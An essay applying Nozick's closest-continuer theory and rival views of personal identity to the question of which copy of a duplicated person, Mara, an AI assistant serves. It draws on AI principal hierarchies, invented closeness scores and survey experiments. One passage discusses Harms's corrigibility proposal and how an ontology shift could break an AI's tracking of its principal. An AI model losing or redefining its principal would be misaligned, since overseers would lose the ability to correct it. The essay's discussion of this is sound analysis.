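# Which copy of a duplicated person an AI assistant should serve: closest-continuer and fission theories as rules

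## Principals, copies and three test cases

Philosophers of personal identity study what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Much of the modern debate centers on imaginary cases in which a machine or a surgeon turns one person into two, each of whom remembers the earlier life and has a fair claim to it. Robert Nozick held that the earlier person lives on as whichever later person continues her most closely, provided that no one else continues her equally closely. Derek Parfit argued that what people care about in survival can be preserved without identity. David Lewis replied that when one person seems to become two, there were two all along, who shared their early life.

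Duplicating a person would also cause trouble for anyone who worked for her. An AI assistant with standing access to her bank account and post would soon have two people giving it orders, each believing that she was the one who set it up. Nozick, Parfit and Lewis wrote about identity and survival, but none of them proposed a rule for assistants, and there seems to be no published work that derives one from their theories. Any rule derived from them needs its own argument, because a true theory of who survives might still make a bad rule about whom to obey. This is also a thought experiment, since nobody has ever made an emulation of a human being, which is a copy that runs as software built from a scan of the person's brain.

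### Who counts as a principal

In law and economics, a principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. Someone selling a house is the principal of her estate agent. AI developers have borrowed the term. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines principals as the people and organisations whose instructions carry weight with Claude and for whom it acts. Other people's interests may also matter without making them principals. If Claude interprets between two people, only the one who wanted the translation is a principal.

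Anthropic recognises three kinds of principal: itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it, with trust falling roughly in that order. A party's role in the conversation determines whether it is an operator or a user, whatever kind of entity it is. A lone developer who builds an app and then uses it is both. The same approach covers copies of Claude. An instance that directs other instances is their operator or user. Another instance may negotiate against Claude on someone else's behalf, and Claude owes that one courtesy but not obedience. Anthropic has therefore already dealt with a small version of the copying problem, in which the assistant is copied rather than the person it serves, by giving instances authority based on their role and not on being the same model.

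*Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly describes a "chain of command" for OpenAI's models, in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each have a level of authority, and the levels settle conflicts. OpenAI (2025) had its models obey users and developers except where an instruction fell into certain categories that called for a refusal or a safer answer. A year later, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had rearranged the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. The roles stayed the same. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI still sets the limits, developers direct their applications inside them, and users steer the work within whatever room remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and judged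 the new text close to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

Suppose a machine duplicates Mara, a woman whose assistant manages her money, letters and medical choices, and the two Maras open separate conversations. Under a definition by role, each is a user, and the assistant helps both. That is fine for a question about train times. It is much less useful when the assistant has looked after one bank account and one pile of letters for years, because knowing that both women are users does not settle whose account it is. The operator could add a rule about account ownership, but would then have to work out which Mara opened the account.

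Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposes AI systems whose single goal is corrigibility, by which he means roughly that the system regards itself as a flawed tool and tries to empower its principal to correct it. How such a system behaves therefore depends on who its principal is. Harms holds that the principal must be a specific person or group of people, not an input channel or whoever happens to know a passphrase. His reason is that a corrigible system must be honest with its principal and must not manipulate it, which makes little sense if the principal is a developer's console. On this view, members of the public who use the system are not its principals but people whom the principal has told it to help. As an example of a group principal, Harms pictures five people whom governments have picked for their wisdom, with the AI answering to their consensus rather than to any single member.

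An AI that serves a person, rather than reading orders from a channel, has to recognise that person. Harms considers this fairly trivial, since human beings are persistent, distinct and discrete, and no harder to pick out than cars. He still counts identification among the weaker points of his strategy, because the AI must always make a judgment of probability before it acts on an order, and he lists a few ways it could pick the wrong principal. In a footnote that bears directly on duplication, he suggests that it might be reasonable to make all of humanity the principal. This would reduce the risk that a shift in the AI's ontology (the stock of concepts with which it sorts the world) breaks its tracking of personal identity and leaves it without a principal. He adds that nobody should deploy such an AI widely, and that it would have to stay in a secure setting, out of reach of bad actors.

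Harms makes this remark in passing, without an example or experiment to support it. Suppose an AI learned to serve Alice while it thought of a person as one living body with one continuous memory, and later came to think of people as patterns of information that could run in several places. It might then find that nothing counts as "Alice" any more, or that too many things do. Duplication would create the same mismatch by changing the world while the AI's concepts stayed the same. The comparison with cars holds only as long as people, like cars, do not split. The remedy in the footnote would not help Mara, who wants an assistant of her own.

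Harms's definition is therefore more useful for a personal assistant, though the developers' limits still apply. The principal of Mara's assistant is the person whose instructions it follows and whose interests it serves.

### What the assistant owes

The loyalty an assistant owes its principal has several parts. One is authority, which concerns whose instructions count. Suppose a user shares an email with Claude, and the email contains an order to pay an invoice today. The sender has no authority, so Anthropic wants Claude to treat the order as information about the email and look to its principals for what to do next.

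Benefit, meaning whose interests the assistant works for, is a separate matter. Infobae describes an example from the new Model Spec in which someone asks for help comparing job offers. The model may consider the person's earlier mention of wanting predictable hours, as long as it states that assumption and lets the person correct it. The employers also have interests in the outcome, but the assistant is not working for them.

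Another issue is confidentiality, or who may see private information. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant and, in a separate conversation, wants to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant booking. The message should mention dietary restrictions and leave out the pregnancy.

Usually one person holds all of this, but sometimes it is divided between people. A father who has the assistant plan his daughter's revision timetable holds the authority while the daughter gets the benefit, and an accountant may be able to read the bank statements but not order a payment. Two copies of Mara could be in a similar position, with one entitled to read the old letters and the other entitled to spend the savings. This suggestion belongs to the theory of loyalty and does not come from Nozick, Parfit or Lewis.

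The parts also differ in how easily they divide. Both copies can read an old letter without either losing anything. Both can live off the savings, though each will have less. Authority is harder to divide. If one copy wants to sell the flat and the other wants to keep it, the assistant cannot obey both, and a compromise such as renting it out for a year may follow neither instruction.

### Exactly alike, or one and the same

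"Identical" can mean exactly alike or one and the same thing, and the puzzle depends on keeping these meanings separate. Two new paperbacks of the same novel may be exactly alike, but they are still two books. Being one and the same thing is called numerical identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, the question of a person's identity over time is a question of numerical identity, which means counting whether the earlier being and the later being are one or two.

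People also use "a different person" more loosely in everyday speech. A man's family may say it of him after a stroke, meaning that he has changed in some way that matters to them. He must still exist in order to have changed, and he still owns his house.

Identity is also easily confused with the evidence for it. A court may be right to identify a burglar by his fingerprints, but the fingerprints do not make him the burglar. He could lose his fingers and still be the same person, and somebody else could, in principle, have the same prints. Passwords and face scans are evidence in the same way. Mara's assistant might have perfect evidence, including a recording of the whole procedure, that still does not settle which of the two people in front of it is Mara, or whether either of them is.

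Logic at least rules out one answer. M is the woman before the copying, and A and B are the two people after it.

1. Suppose that both later people are numerically identical to the earlier one: A = M and B = M.
2. Identity is symmetric, so if B = M then M = B. It is also transitive: if A = M and M = B, then A = B. On the supposition, then, A and B are one person.
3. But A and B are two people. A can be asleep while B writes a letter. The supposition is false, and at most one of them is M.

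Exact likeness creates no such contradiction. A and B can both be exactly like M, and exactly like each other, at the moment of copying, though they will begin to differ as soon as they see different things.

The argument does not settle whether A is Mara, B is, or neither is. It also depends on the assumption that "M" named just one person, which Lewis rejects. If the argument holds, the assistant cannot serve both copies on the ground that each is Mara, but it might still serve both on some other ground.

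Going further requires an account of what makes someone the same person over time, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists psychological-continuity views as the most popular. On these views, a future being is Mara if it inherits her memories, beliefs, preferences and so on in the right way. Their defenders differ on whether this inheritance needs underlying physical continuity and whether to add a clause that excludes branching. On brute-physical views, Mara is whoever later has her body, or is the same organism, regardless of psychology. In most lives both kinds of view give the same answer, because memories and body stay together. They give different answers in an old example from Bernard Williams, in which a man called Charlie loses his memories and acquires accurate memories of Guy Fawkes's life. His memories would make him Fawkes, but he still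 has Charlie's body.

### Mara's three cases

The original is Mara as she was before the duplication, and a copy is anyone who results from it, including a person who keeps the original body. Calling that person a copy sounds odd when she has only got up from the scanner and gone home, but calling her "the original" would settle the question by definition.

The cases also generously assume that every copy is a person, including emulations. Whether a computer could be a person is disputed, but if an emulation were just a clever program, the assistant would hardly need a theory of identity to refuse its orders. The cases further assume that the assistant knows exactly what happened, that nobody is lying, and that no court or bank steps in to decide the matter, though in reality they surely would.

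In the unequal case, technicians harmlessly scan Mara and start an emulation from the scan, while her body lives on as before. Both copies remember lying down in the scanner. The emulation asks the assistant to pay a year's computing costs out of the savings, but the biological copy had planned to spend the money on a new roof. Most people would probably side with the biological copy, and a brute-physical theorist can easily explain why she is Mara. This is harder for a believer in psychological continuity, because both copies inherit Mara's mind. The difference has to come from something else, such as the unbroken life of the brain in which that mind has always run. The emulation may accept all this and still point out that she remembers earning the money.

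The crossed case sets body against memory, much as Williams did with Charlie, except that here both claimants exist at once. Just after Mara is scanned, an injury wipes out most of the memory in her body, while the emulation made from the scan survives intact. The injured woman has Mara's face, her fingerprints and the body that her medical records describe, but knows very little about her life. The emulation knows why Mara chose each investment, which friends were waiting for an answer, and what she thought about risky surgery. Suppose that doctors now propose a risky operation on the injured body. The emulation can report what Mara would have said, but the injured woman would undergo the operation, and she may want something else. Authority, benefit and confidence diverge more here than in the other cases. It is hard to believe that better memory entitles the emulation to refuse the operation,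 or that the injured woman should be free to read forty years of letters from people she would not recognise.

In the equal case, the scan destroys Mara's body, and two emulations that are exactly alike start at the same moment. This is the purest form of fission, in which two later people continue one earlier person. It is also a tie, meaning that no copy is clearly closer to the original than every other. On a brute-physical view, Mara is dead, and the assistant is dealing with two strangers who remember being her. On a psychological view, each emulation has everything that would have made her Mara if the other had never started. The assistant cannot favour the one with the original body or the one who started first, because neither has the body and both started together. If the two wake in matching surroundings, their first messages may have the same wording and still conflict, since each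 asks for the savings to go into an account that only she can open.

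## Nozick's rule: serve the closest continuer

If at most one of the two later women can be Mara, the assistant needs a way to pick her out. Nozick (1981) proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* that someone can be Mara tomorrow only if she is Mara's closest continuer, which means roughly the person who carries on most of what Mara was. She has to be closer than everyone else, so if two people tie for closest, neither of them is Mara.

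To be the same person as the original, a continuer must be both the closest and close enough. Nozick held that the kind of thing in question determines how close is close enough and which features count. He called his view a schema, and it does not specify how to weigh a body against a memory. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, describes the completed schema as a metric in which each dimension has a weight. According to Harold Noonan (2003), in *Personal Identity*, Nozick's theory gives psychological continuity great weight for persons, though Nozick thought that different people could properly choose different weights.

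Nozick found a further condition by imagining a series of operations, assuming that half a brain can carry a person's whole psychology. If surgeons move one half into a new body and the old body dies, he thought, the patient survives in the new body. If they remove a damaged half and discard it, the patient survives in the old body. In the third case, they leave one half in the old body and move the other into a new body, where a second person wakes up. The person in the old body looks like the closer continuer, because he has more of that body, but Nozick hesitated. Perhaps the two were tied, or perhaps he was not closer by enough, since a winner "must decisively beat out the competition".

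Coburn (1985) pointed out in *Personal Identity Revisited* that Nozick first raises this condition as a mere possibility and about twenty pages later seems to adopt it. An assistant still has a practical reason to apply it, because its measurements of memory and character would be rough, and it should not decide who gets a house based on a difference that could be measurement error.

### Growing out of the original

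A continuer's features must resemble the original person's and be caused by them. Nozick imagined that, as you die, molecules elsewhere in the universe happen to form an exact copy of your brain, inside a similar but healthier body. The new person would insist that he was you. Nozick denied that this person is you, or any continuer of you, because nothing about you produced him.

Noonan explains the causal link by asking whether the later person would have been different if the earlier one had been. If Mara had learned Greek as a girl, an emulation made from a scan of her brain would know Greek, but the chance double would still know exactly what he knows now.

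A later person can also descend from an earlier one without being much like them. Nozick's example is a person whose psychology changes drastically after an injury or trauma. The injured woman in the crossed case is therefore a continuer of Mara, whatever she has forgotten. Nozick also allowed that something could continue a thing across a gap in its existence, and he compared such gaps to the way a message travels along telephone wires. So an emulation that starts a year after the scan could still be a continuer.

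*Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) begins with a real case of rival claimants. Arnaud du Tilh took the name of Martin Guerre, who had gone to war, and lived with Guerre's wife and children for three years. Then Guerre came home, and du Tilh was hanged in 1560. However well du Tilh played the part, he had not grown from the boy Guerre had been. An assistant that follows Nozick therefore needs to know how each claimant came to exist, so a quiz about Mara's childhood will not be enough.

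The causal test does not exclude every impostor by itself. A man who has memorised Mara's diaries knows things about her life because she lived it, so some of what he knows depends causally on her. He is still excluded because he is not nearly close enough to her. He has a different body and temper, and he has only read about the holidays she remembers.

### A ship and a circle of philosophers

Nozick's reason for making identity depend on a comparison is easiest to see in the ship of Theseus. A shipwright replaces a ship's planks one at a time until none of the originals is left. Most people accept that it is still the same ship. But somebody has kept the old planks and now reassembles them in their original arrangement, so there are two ships.

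Each ship has a claim to be Theseus's, one through its unbroken history of sailing and repair and the other because it has all the original timber. Noonan observes that if the rebuilt ship were the only one, it would be absurd to deny that it was Theseus's, because people can take a ship apart and reassemble it. So a rule that required the original planks would wrongly exclude the repaired ship, and a rule that required an unbroken history would wrongly exclude a ship that had spent the winter in pieces. A rule that accepted either feature would make two ships one and the same. Nozick's solution was to count both features and identify Theseus's ship as whichever does better overall.

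If the features have equal weight, there is a tie and neither ship is the original, although either would have been if it had existed alone. If unbroken history counts for more, the repaired ship is the original. Nozick also allowed that our concepts may be too imprecise to settle such a case, and that people may have to decide. People can accept that about ships but, as he noted, not about themselves, and Mara's copies would be unlikely to accept it from an assistant.

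His other example concerns the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria and Germany. In Nozick's partly invented version, which Noonan retells, the group has twenty members. Three of them reach Istanbul and keep meeting through the war. In 1943 they hear that all the others are dead and declare that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine others had reached the United States and had been meeting there all along. The three happily admit that they were mistaken, and that the Circle is in America and their own group is an offshoot.

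Three of the twenty members would have been enough to continue the Vienna Circle if nobody else had, so the required closeness can be quite low for a discussion group. Nozick wanted to use the case to refute the principle that whether a later thing is the same as an earlier one depends only on those two things. In a 1982 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Bernard Williams said he took the Vienna Circle to be Nozick's one direct counterexample to that principle, while the cases about persons mostly developed and clarified the theory. Williams had called the counterexample weak in his review of Nozick's book.

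Noonan thinks Nozick's Vienna Circle example can be explained without supposing that the same thing went to Istanbul in one version of events and to America in another. The Istanbul group claims the title "Vienna Circle" in 1943, and in 1945 the claim turns out to have been wrong.

That is a fair objection to Nozick's metaphysics, but a weaker one to a rule for assistants. Mara's assistant must decide who counts as the account holder, which is something like awarding a title, and it seems reasonable to award a title by comparing the claimants. But the example is a weak guide here because so little is at stake in it. The philosophers in Istanbul can go on meeting every week without the name, while a copy of Mara who loses the title also loses her savings and her post.

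### Four ways the comparison can end

Woike and colleagues present Nozick's theory as a decision tree with three questions. The first is whether the original has any continuer. If a fire destroyed both Mara's body and the only file of her scan, she would have no continuer and would no longer exist.

If there are continuers, the next question is whether any of them is close enough. Woike and colleagues imagine a ship that burns to ash while a swarm of fish happens to follow its planned route. Nobody would call the fish the ship. The example is slightly odd, because nothing about the ship made the fish swim that way, so under Nozick's definition they probably aren't continuers at all. A better example might be a person who survives an accident with her body intact but almost nothing left of her mind. She is plainly a continuer of the original person, but someone who gives most weight to psychology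 may think she isn't close enough.

The last question is whether one of the close continuers is closest. Barrette (2008), in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, illustrates both answers with a science-fiction transporter that destroys the traveller and rebuilds her elsewhere. If it malfunctions and produces two exact copies, they tie, and on Nozick's theory neither is the traveller. If it produces one normal copy and one that is inside out, the normal copy is the traveller. Smaller differences might also break a tie. Woike and colleagues mention that one copy may have served as the model for the other or come into existence earlier, although people could dismiss such differences as trivial.

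Requiring a decisive win has an odd effect when there are more than two copies. Suppose that a win requires a lead of 0.10 and that three copies have closeness 0.70, 0.64 and 0.58. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third. Nobody wins, because the first copy leads the second by only 0.06. In practice, the assistant needs to compare only the two closest copies.

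Nozick and Noonan also word the condition differently. In Nozick's version, the winner must be enough closer than any other continuer. In Noonan's summary, there is a tie when more than one continuer is sufficiently close. With a threshold of 0.50, a copy at 0.55 would fail Nozick's test if someone else stood at 0.48, but on Noonan's wording the person at 0.48 is not close enough to create a tie. Noonan's wording seems kinder as a rule for an assistant, since a person who could never be the principal can't keep someone else from being the principal. The difference does not affect Mara's cases, in which every copy is above the threshold.

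### From identity to loyalty

A rule for an assistant needs an extra premise, which Nozick did not supply, that the assistant owes its loyalty only to the original person, whatever changes she goes through. In ordinary life this is close to what people expect. Mara set up the assistant to serve her, and it should go on serving her after she changes her job or religion or has a hip replaced. The premise is harder to defend when someone else also remembers setting up the assistant.

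The size of this step depends partly on whether Nozick's theory is metaphysical or practical. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, notes that Nozick denies that persons can split but allows that human beings can, which may make "person" look like a practical notion rather than a metaphysical one. Slors rejects that reading and defends the view as metaphysics. If he is right, the theory concerns a fact about who Mara is, and whether an assistant should care about that fact remains open. The step would be smaller on the practical reading, because calling someone Mara would already be partly a decision about who gets what.

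Nozick gave no figures for persons, so the following weights are invented, purely to show how a rule would work. Each copy gets a score from 0 to 1 for how much of Mara's body, memory and character has come down to her:

closeness = (0.30 × body) + (0.35 × memory) + (0.35 × character)

The threshold of 0.50 and the required margin of 0.10 are also invented. The assistant uses the history of the copying and these scores as inputs, then takes four steps.

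1. List everyone now existing whose body, memory or character grew causally out of Mara's. If there is nobody, the assistant has no principal.
2. Work out the closeness of each person on the list. If nobody reaches 0.50, the assistant has no principal.
3. If there are two or more people, subtract the second-highest closeness from the highest. If the difference is less than 0.10, it is a tie, and the rule selects nobody.
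4. Otherwise, serve the person with the highest closeness. She receives all the authority, benefit and confidence that the assistant owed to Mara, and the other copies receive none.

The second step can be harsh even when no one has been copied. Suppose an accident wipes out all of Mara's memory and half of her character. Her closeness is then 0.30 for body, 0 for memory and 0.175 for character, a total of 0.475, which is below the threshold. An assistant that followed the rule would stop looking after her just when she most needed help. A lower threshold would include her, but also more distant continuers.

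The rule must also specify when the assistant makes the comparison. Nozick considered several ways of tracing a thing through time. In one, each stage is the closest continuer of the stage just before it. In another, every later stage has to be the closest continuer of the original, and Nozick saw that this could make the thing's identity switch repeatedly between candidates.

Hopping between copies would be miserable for the people the assistant serves. The biological copy might win, live with the assistant for a year and then have a stroke that takes most of her memory. If the assistant compared everyone with the Mara who lay down in the scanner again, the emulation might come out ahead, and the savings would pass to the emulation while the other woman was in hospital. The assistant should instead compare the copies once, when the copying is over, and then follow the winner from one stage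 to the next. This would also keep an old woman from losing her assistant because she no longer resembles the person she was at twenty.

Nozick also required the original to be the later person's closest predecessor. This would matter if somebody made an emulation from two people's memories. The emulation might continue Mara better than anyone else does, but continue the other person even more closely. Each of Mara's copies comes from Mara alone, so her assistant can ignore this requirement.

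### Scores for Mara's copies

With the invented weights, the three cases come out as follows.

| Case | Copy | Body | Memory | Character | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Biological copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Unequal | Emulation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Crossed | Injured woman | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Crossed | Emulation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Equal | First emulation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
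| Equal | Second emulation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

In the unequal case, the biological copy scores 0.30 higher and becomes the principal, so the assistant pays for the roof and not for the computing. Nozick discussed a similar case in which someone measures you precisely and builds a physical duplicate. He thought it intuitive that you continue and that the duplicate is somebody else. Someone who believes mainly in psychological continuity can agree with him, because with these scores even a modest weight for the body separates two copies with the same mind.

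If the biological copy had died in the scanner, the emulation would have been the closest continuer, since 0.70 is well above the threshold. Nozick might have accepted this, though his own example makes a stronger case for survival. He thought a dying patient could survive the transfer of their brain patterns to a blank brain in another body, by a process that removes the patterns from the old brain as it proceeds. He remarked that such a process gives more continuity, or at least a stronger impression of it, than sending the patterns in digital code. An emulation starts from digital code and has no new brain, so someone could share Nozick's view of the dying patient and still score the emulation lower.

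The result is much closer in the crossed case. The injured woman scores 0.30 for her body, 0.07 for memory and 0.21 for character, for a total of 0.58. The emulation leads by 0.12, just over the required margin. If the injured woman had kept three tenths of her memory instead of two tenths, she would have scored 0.615, and the result would have been a tie.

The result also depends on comparing both copies with Mara as she was before the scan. For a moment after the scan, the woman on the table was still uninjured and would have scored 1.00. The emulation came from the scan, not from that woman, so in a strict stage-by-stage comparison only the injured woman would continue her. Her score of 0.58 would be close enough for her to keep the assistant.

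Nozick worried about a similar case, in which half of a sick man's brain is already awake in a new body while the old body lingers for an hour or a fortnight. He thought it unfair for a person to be "doomed by an echo of his former self". In his view, the man could survive in the new body despite an overlap of one minute, but not one of three years. Noonan calls this longer-term version of the theory "global" and says it is biased towards longevity. On that version, the emulation is probably the closest continuer again, because the uninjured woman existed so briefly. If the same damage happened years after the scan instead of on the same day, the assistant would stay with the biological copy, but the rule sets no exact date at which the answer changes.

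The rule also seems to give the emulation too much if she is the closest continuer, because the assistant would then serve only her, even in decisions about the injured woman's medical care. When the doctors propose the risky operation, the assistant would take instructions from the emulation, although the injured woman is the one who would undergo it. The injured woman could still speak to the doctors herself, but the assistant that holds her records would be working for the emulation.

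When the two emulations are equally close to Mara, the rule selects neither, so it does not settle their dispute over the savings. Nozick's theory implies that Mara no longer exists, though he did not think she should regard this as like death.

### One principal at most

The rule's great advantage for loyalty is that it never produces two principals, because if one copy leads every other by 0.10, no other copy can lead her. In the unequal case, an assistant that served both women would have to choose between spending the same money on a roof or on computing, and it might learn something from one that she wanted to keep from the other. With a single principal, it follows one set of instructions and serves one person's interests. A claimant also gains nothing by calling first or being more persuasive. If the claimants agree on the weights and the facts, each can do the sum herself and get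 the same answer.

The rule disadvantages the emulation. Her closeness is 0.70 in all three cases, yet she receives nothing in the unequal case and everything in the crossed case. She remembers earning the money just as clearly in both. Identity has to be all or nothing, because nobody can be 70 per cent one and the same person as Mara, but benefit and confidence are easier to divide. Woike and colleagues report that even Nozick thought people should care about their other continuers in proportion to how close they are. An assistant that followed the rule strictly would refuse to show the emulation a letter she remembers writing.

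## Who sets the measure of closeness, and what people choose

The emulation wins the crossed case because the body makes up only 0.30 of the score. Someone who thinks of herself mainly as a living body would consider that far too little, and Nozick would not have said she was wrong. Woike and colleagues quote a passage in which he denied that there is "simply one correct measure of closeness for persons". He thought that each person chooses which features count and how much, and that this choice helps determine who she actually is, as well as who she believes she is. Two people facing the same operation could therefore disagree about which patient would be them afterwards, and each could be right about her own case.

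People decide what matters in a ship, but Cooper explains that on Nozick's account a self decides this for itself. The self begins with an act of self-reference, in which someone thinks of herself as "I", and gathers other things around it as parts of itself. It can add features, drop them or change their weights throughout life, and different people can choose differently. These choices are limited because the concept of a person comes from outside the self and has its own rules, so nobody can define herself as a number, for example.

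If Nozick is right, the assistant's opinion about what matters in a person is irrelevant, and it has to learn Mara's weights. Suppose she gives 0.60 to her body and 0.20 each to memory and character. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, and the threshold of 0.50 and the margin of 0.10 stay the same.

| Case | Copy | Closeness with body at 0.30 | Closeness with body at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
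| Unequal | Biological copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unequal | Emulation | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Crossed | Injured woman | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Crossed | Emulation | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Equal | Each emulation | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The new weights reverse the result in the crossed case. The injured woman is now clearly the closest continuer, so the assistant takes its instructions about the risky operation from the person who would undergo it. In the equal case, the rule still selects nobody, but for a different reason. With the earlier weights, either emulation would have been Mara if the other had never started. With the new weights, neither is close enough, so even a single emulation running alone after Mara's death would not be Mara, despite having her memories.

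The new weights also help the accident victim who was never copied but lost all her memory and half her character. Her score rises from 0.475, which was too low for her to keep the assistant, to 0.70.

The assistant would need to know Mara's weights quite precisely. Let *w* be the weight she gives to her body, with the rest split equally between memory and character. In the crossed case the emulation scores 1 − *w* and the injured woman scores 0.4 + 0.6*w*. The emulation wins if *w* is about 0.31 or less, the injured woman wins if it is about 0.44 or more, and anything in between is a tie. An assistant that put *w* at 0.30 when the truth was 0.33 would choose the emulation when the two were actually tied.

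Few people could say whether their body counts for 0.30 or 0.33 of their identity. The assistant could look for hints in what Mara has written, such as whether she fears dementia more than paralysis. But she might dread dementia because it is frightening and humiliating, without believing that it would make her somebody else. The assistant could also ask her, preferably before she is copied, because afterwards each copy has a stake in the answer.

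Mara may also have no precise measure of closeness for the assistant to learn. Coburn teasingly wonders whether Nozick's hesitation over the half-brain case means that, by his own theory, Nozick was not a determinate person, because his measure of closeness was too vague. The same worry applies to Mara. If the weights in her measure help make her who she is and she has never settled them, some questions about which copy is Mara have no answer.

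### Two copies with different measures

Copies can also disagree about the weights. Coburn imagines two close continuers of George who live in different parts of the galaxy and use different measures of closeness. If each measure favours the person who uses it, he says, there is presumably no fact about which of them is George.

In the crossed case, the injured woman might come to think that her body is most of what she is, while the emulation thinks the same about her mind. The injured woman leads by 0.76 to 0.40 if the body gets a weight of 0.60, but the emulation leads by 0.70 to 0.58 if the body gets 0.30. Each names herself, and both may be sincere. An emulation who believed that persons are mainly bodies would have to conclude that she was not Mara, which few people would find easy to believe about themselves.

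An obvious reply is that the assistant should use the original's weighting. Before the scan there was only one Mara, and nobody disputes that the weights were hers. Using them also avoids a circle, because the assistant can identify them without first deciding which copy is the real Mara. If it needed the real Mara's weights to make that decision, it would have to know the answer before it could start.

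Nozick, however, allowed people to change their weights. Barrette describes a range of cases, from a person who goes on identifying with the same things as before to one who judges herself to be the same person by entirely new standards. He calls the second kind of change revolutionary, and his examples include Saul on the road to Damascus and Malcolm X's rise from petty crime to political leadership. Most people would say that Saul survived his conversion. It seems odd to freeze Mara's weights because someone scanned her, if she could otherwise have revised them next year.

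The rule already partly addresses this, because the assistant compares the copies only once. It chooses between them using Mara's weights at the time of the scan. The chosen copy can then revise those weights, but the new ones would apply only to later duplications. This works well in the equal case, because both emulations start with the same weights and can disagree about them only later.

The reply is less secure as an interpretation of Nozick. According to Barrette, the self that forms now also takes in its own past, including the selves it formed earlier. Each copy could therefore count Mara as its past self by its own present standards, and nothing in that account lets the earlier standards overrule this. Barrette thinks the theory is too permissive. He gives the example of a Jewish man who can save his family only by becoming a sincere Nazi, and who changes what he cares about in order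 to do it. Barrette argues that a radical change preserves the person only to the extent that it is valuable. That may be right, but an assistant following this rule would have to decide which of its principal's radical changes were improvements.

The original's weighting is easier to defend as a rule of loyalty. Mara was the assistant's undisputed principal when she held those weights, and neither copy can change them afterwards to suit herself. This defence rests on what the assistant owed Mara, so it would hold even if Nozick were wrong about identity.

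Hayman (2010), in *Personal Identity as a Social Concept*, objects to giving the individual so much control. On what he calls a "hard" interpretation, Nozick lets a person decide by herself what continues her, though the people around her also depend on knowing who she is. Hayman points out that much of Kafka's story about Gregor Samsa, who wakes up as an enormous bug, concerns the effect on his family. He also thinks Nozick's account allows a softer interpretation that takes other people into account.

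Mara's sister might reasonably refuse to accept that a computer program is her sister just because Mara once gave her own body a low weight. But the assistant works for Mara and has no independent claim on her, so her weights can settle whom it serves even if her sister doesn't have to accept them.

### Splitting a traveller in two

Woike, Collard and Hood studied which weights people use. They recruited 1,525 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them to imagine an accident during hyperspace travel. Two people will arrive at the destination, and the traveller will no longer exist in her present state. The traveller has five features: body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. Each feature goes to one of the two arrivals, and the other gets that feature from a random person of the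 same age and gender. Each participant saw one of the 32 possible ways to divide the features.

In Study 1, 704 participants divided $100,000 of insurance money between the two arrivals. They gave more to an arrival who had their personality or their memory. Each of these two effects had a partial eta squared of 0.06, which means the feature accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in answers that the other features did not explain. Body, friends and possessions had no significant effect. The most common answer was an equal split. When one arrival had the memory and the other had the personality, more than half the participants divided the money roughly equally.

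An equal split is hard to interpret because a participant might think that both arrivals are equally close to her, or that both are strangers and deserve the same. In ordinary experiments, many people share money equally with strangers. Some participants also ignored the instructions and used the money to make up for whatever an arrival had lost.

Study 2 removed the option of sharing. In its scenario, a distant relative has left the traveller an inheritance that nobody can divide or sell, and 821 new participants had to choose one arrival as the heir. Memory now had by far the largest effect. The odds of choosing an arrival were 9.52 times as high when that arrival, rather than the other, had the traveller's memory. The figure was 3.73 for personality, 1.58 for the body and 1.45 for friends. Possessions, at 1.18, had no significant effect.

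The researchers also combined each choice with how easy the participant had found it. On that measure, the effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.27 for memory, 0.11 for personality, 0.02 for the body and 0.01 for friends. Participants found the choice hardest when memory and personality had gone to different people, as closest-continuer theory would predict.

Some participants broke the logical rule that one person can't be identical to two. In Study 1, a minority that Woike and colleagues describe as numerous agreed that the traveller was now both people. The researchers reported average ratings, not the percentage who agreed. In Study 2, average agreement with "You are two people after the incident" was 2.19, compared with 3.42 for having survived and 1.73 for no longer existing. The averages don't show how sharply participants were divided, at least in Study 1, where some agreed strongly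 and more disagreed strongly. One group said both that they were two people and that they did not exist.

The researchers had suspected that letting people divide the money encouraged them to see themselves in both arrivals. When people had to choose between the arrivals instead, they identified less with the one they favoured less, but their agreement that they were two people hardly changed.

Earlier experiments had found the same pattern. Woike and colleagues describe work by Rips and colleagues, who told participants about an animal whose particles ended up in two later animals. Most participants judged that both were the original, and they gave similar answers about icebergs. Weaver and Turri tested a case about people, in which a transporter duplicates a traveller, and participants were willing to say that one person was in two places at once. Weaver and Turri used multiple-choice questions,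 so the sliding scales in the hyperspace study can't fully explain the pattern.

These answers may be mistakes. The researchers did not point out the contradiction to participants, and many might have changed their minds if they had seen it. Participants may also have meant something looser, such as that both arrivals would carry on the traveller's life. They rated the five features as about equally important for identity and for survival, so they do not seem to have distinguished the two questions.

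### Default weights

The inheritance results could give the assistant a starting point if it knew nothing about Mara's view. The odds in Study 2 come from coefficients of 2.25 for memory, 1.32 for personality and 0.45 for the body. If the assistant ignores friends and possessions, treats personality as character and scales the coefficients to add up to 1, it gets weights of about 0.56 for memory, 0.33 for character and 0.11 for the body. This conversion is rough, and Woike and colleagues do not make it.

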